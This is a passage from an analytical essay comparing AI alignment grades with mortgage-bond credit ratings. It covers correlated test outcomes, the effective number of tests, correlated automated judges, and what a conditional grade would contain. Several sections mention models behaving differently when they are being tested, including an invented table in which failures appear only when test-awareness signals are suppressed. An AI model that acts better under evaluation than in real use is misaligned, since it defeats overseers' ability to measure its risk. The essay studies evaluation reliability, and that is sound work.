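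The comparison is weaker for how grades are reused. CDO models took mortgage-bond ratings as inputs, so one error spread through hundreds of deals. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that regulators increasingly use benchmarks to assess AI systems. A company that builds a product on a well-graded model may also assume that the grade covers the product. But no standard formula turns one alignment grade into another, so errors have fewer ways to spread automatically.

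The most important similarity is a hidden common cause. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The remainders were correlated, and more strongly for more capable models. However many models were averaged, the variance of the remainder could fall only from 0.021 to 0.010, so a large group of models would reduce it about as much as two independent ones.

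Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, although Kim and colleagues found that it did on multiple-choice questions. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models.

In a simulated market, the shared behaviour did no harm while the traders had accurate information, and prices tracked true values better as AI traders replaced random ones. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which put the asset's worth at 25% to 30% below its true value. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Tests with accurate information alone would not have revealed this, much as loan records from a housing boom did not show the effect of falling house prices.

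### Where the comparison breaks down

Later defaults could show that a AAA rating was wrong. S&P's model gave AAA bonds a probability of default, which MacKenzie could compare with the share that defaulted. Alignment grades seldom come with a probability. Without one, no number of incidents would contradict a C+, or a grade that only compares a model with reference systems. Such grades are weaker claims than AAA ratings were, but it is also harder to find out whether they were too generous.

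The agencies had short mortgage records but could calibrate their scales on decades of corporate defaults. AI has no comparable record of failures, and Nagaraj and Lee note that attackers keep changing their methods, which makes past failure rates a poor guide to future ones. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses, and charged more where evidence was limited. Insurers could do the same for AI, but their premiums would be no more reliable than the tests used to set them.

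AI testers can run experiments, which is a large advantage. Nobody in 2005 could stage a national fall in house prices to see which bonds would default. An AI tester can run a positive control by checking whether a test detects a known flaw in a model.

In Kaur's example of how to use the result, a test catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. When a new model passes, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the test instead flags 85% of acceptable models, a pass reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur says developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

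Tranching magnified small errors in default probability, and a grade for a single model has no such mechanism. If an agent has a chance *h* of doing something harmful at each step, its chance of doing so at least once in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Nagaraj and Lee use this formula to show that risk builds up as an agent works longer without review. But if the true *h* is twice the estimate, the result at most doubles.

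Layering safeguards magnifies estimation errors again. If harm gets through only when three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time, harm gets through once in 1,000 attempts. If each actually fails 20% of the time, harm gets through eight times in 1,000. The safeguards act like the junior tranches of a deal, and errors in probability and correlation affect a claim about the whole stack as much as they affected a senior tranche's rating.

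Arrangers adapted to the rating method, but an analyst's scrutiny did not make the loans themselves perform better. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, and Nagaraj and Lee say this has "no banking analogue". If a model does this, more tests of the same kind will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Even BBB− subprime bonds from the peak years did not all default at once. Copies of one model vary less than those bonds did. They all have the same flaws, although randomness in their outputs means they won't all show a flaw at the same moment. Shared flaws are also easier to repair, because a developer can retrain or withdraw a model everywhere it runs, while a rating agency that found a problem in a mortgage pool could only downgrade the bonds.

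That remedy has limits. A developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model does not undo a data theft or an irrevocable payment. A retrained model is also a new model, so its predecessor's grade may not apply. Weil's insurers would reassess a developer after every major training run.

### What are 1,000 clean tests worth?

If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. This 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05.

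Now suppose that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, perhaps because one judge scores all the tests and tends to miss the same kind of failure. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would measure the failure rate equally precisely:

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With *n* = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, the effective number is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Passing 20 independent tests gives an upper bound of roughly 14%. Even a million tests would count as no more than 20 independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. Moody's diversity score was the same kind of measure for bonds.

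The 14% is an approximation. The formula matches the variance of the average result, but the chance of seeing no failures depends on how the failures cluster. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups of tests. If all 1,000 tests are treated as one group, this model gives a bound of about 4% at the same correlation.

A different pattern gives a much worse bound. Suppose that in 5% of test rounds the model never fails, and in the other 95% it fails about 51% of the time. Its average failure rate is then about 49%, and two outcomes from the same round still have a correlation of 0.05. But one tester in 20 will see 1,000 passes in a row.

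| What links the outcomes of 1,000 clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| Correlation of 0.05 within groups of 25 similar prompts, effective-number formula | 0.7% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between all tests, beta-binomial model | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between all tests, effective-number formula | 14% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between all tests, two kinds of test round | 49% |

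The second row shows that similar prompts alone cause little trouble if the groups are small and independent of one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard correction for such groups. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the correction was negligible for people's votes on Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, because few prompts appeared more than once. That check covers only links between votes on the same prompt, so it could not reveal a cause that affected every vote.

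Automated judges' errors are much more highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

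Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, and using 20 ratings barely changed that figure.

No formula of this kind covers conditions that the tests never sampled. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that fails only in situations missing from the test. It would pass any number of tests, but it could fail in nearly all real use if those situations were common there. A correlation estimated from the test results would not reveal the problem either, because those results contain no failures.

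### What would a conditional grade contain?

A conditional grade would come with the conditions under which it holds, starting with where the test situations came from and which kinds of use they left out (the evaluation distribution). If evaluators published every prompt, developers could train on them, so Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding details that could undermine a test's validity.

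The grade would then give results separately for each set of conditions. Here is an invented example, which treats the tests as independent:

| Test conditions | Tests | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Hostile prompts | 600 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Ordinary requests, with the model's internal signals of test awareness suppressed | 200 | 2 | 3.1% |
| Tasks lasting several days | 0 | – | None |

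The overall failure rate is 0.2%, or 8 in 3,800, but it depends on the mix of tests. It also doesn't show that the model failed on ordinary requests only when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Suppressing that awareness might also have damaged the model in some other way, so the third row would need more investigation before anyone treated it as the true failure rate.

Next, the grader would state which changes in its assumptions would lower the grade. Suppose the top grade requires an overall failure rate below 0.2%. Given the upper bounds in the first two rows, the model qualifies only if hostile prompts make up less than about 5% of its use. It does not qualify at all if the third row is a better guide to ordinary use than the first. American law already requires something similar for structured products, but in 2020 Moody's did not follow its own published sensitivities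 when they implied Aaa downgrades. An AI grader would have to commit in advance to lowering the grade when a condition failed.

The last part would be evidence from a different source, such as incidents in real use, or tests designed and judged independently by another group. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes to show who reported each score and whether anyone else had reported one for the same test. This is useful, but a second score from the same prompts and judges adds little, just as a third rating added little to a CDO when the agencies' models were so alike. A positive control is also valuable, because it checks whether the test can detect a problem known to be there.

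Current reports fall far short of this standard. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both failures and tests. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers could not calculate the failure rate per response. *Audit Cards* (2025) also found that most evaluation reports left out crucial context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest.

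### The case for a single grade

Few buyers or legislators will read a table for every model, but a single grade lets them compare models quickly. IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) cites Moody's first railroad bond ratings, from 1909, as a precedent and says that defaults and losses fell afterwards. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* instead cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later.

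A single grade also makes it easier to hold developers accountable. A regulator can set a minimum grade, and everyone can see when a developer's grade falls. Both are harder with a long list of qualified findings, from which a developer can pick the flattering ones.

But easy comparison also let investors buy AAA tranches without understanding the models behind them. Crash tests are a more encouraging precedent than bond ratings, partly because later accidents can show whether highly rated cars protect people better. Alignment grades do not yet have a similar record of real-world outcomes.

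A single grade also can't easily both encourage openness and report the grader's honest estimate of risk. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* discusses what a grader should do when a developer refuses access. A low grade encourages openness but may not match the grader's honest estimate, and giving that estimate instead lets a developer with something to hide gain by refusing.

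A single grade is worth keeping for comparison and accountability, provided that it depends on the weakest important result instead of an average. In the invented example, the grade would reflect the 3.1% bound until further tests explained it, and it would not cover tasks lasting several days. The conditions would also have to appear next to the letter, in more detail than Europe's "(sf)" label gives.
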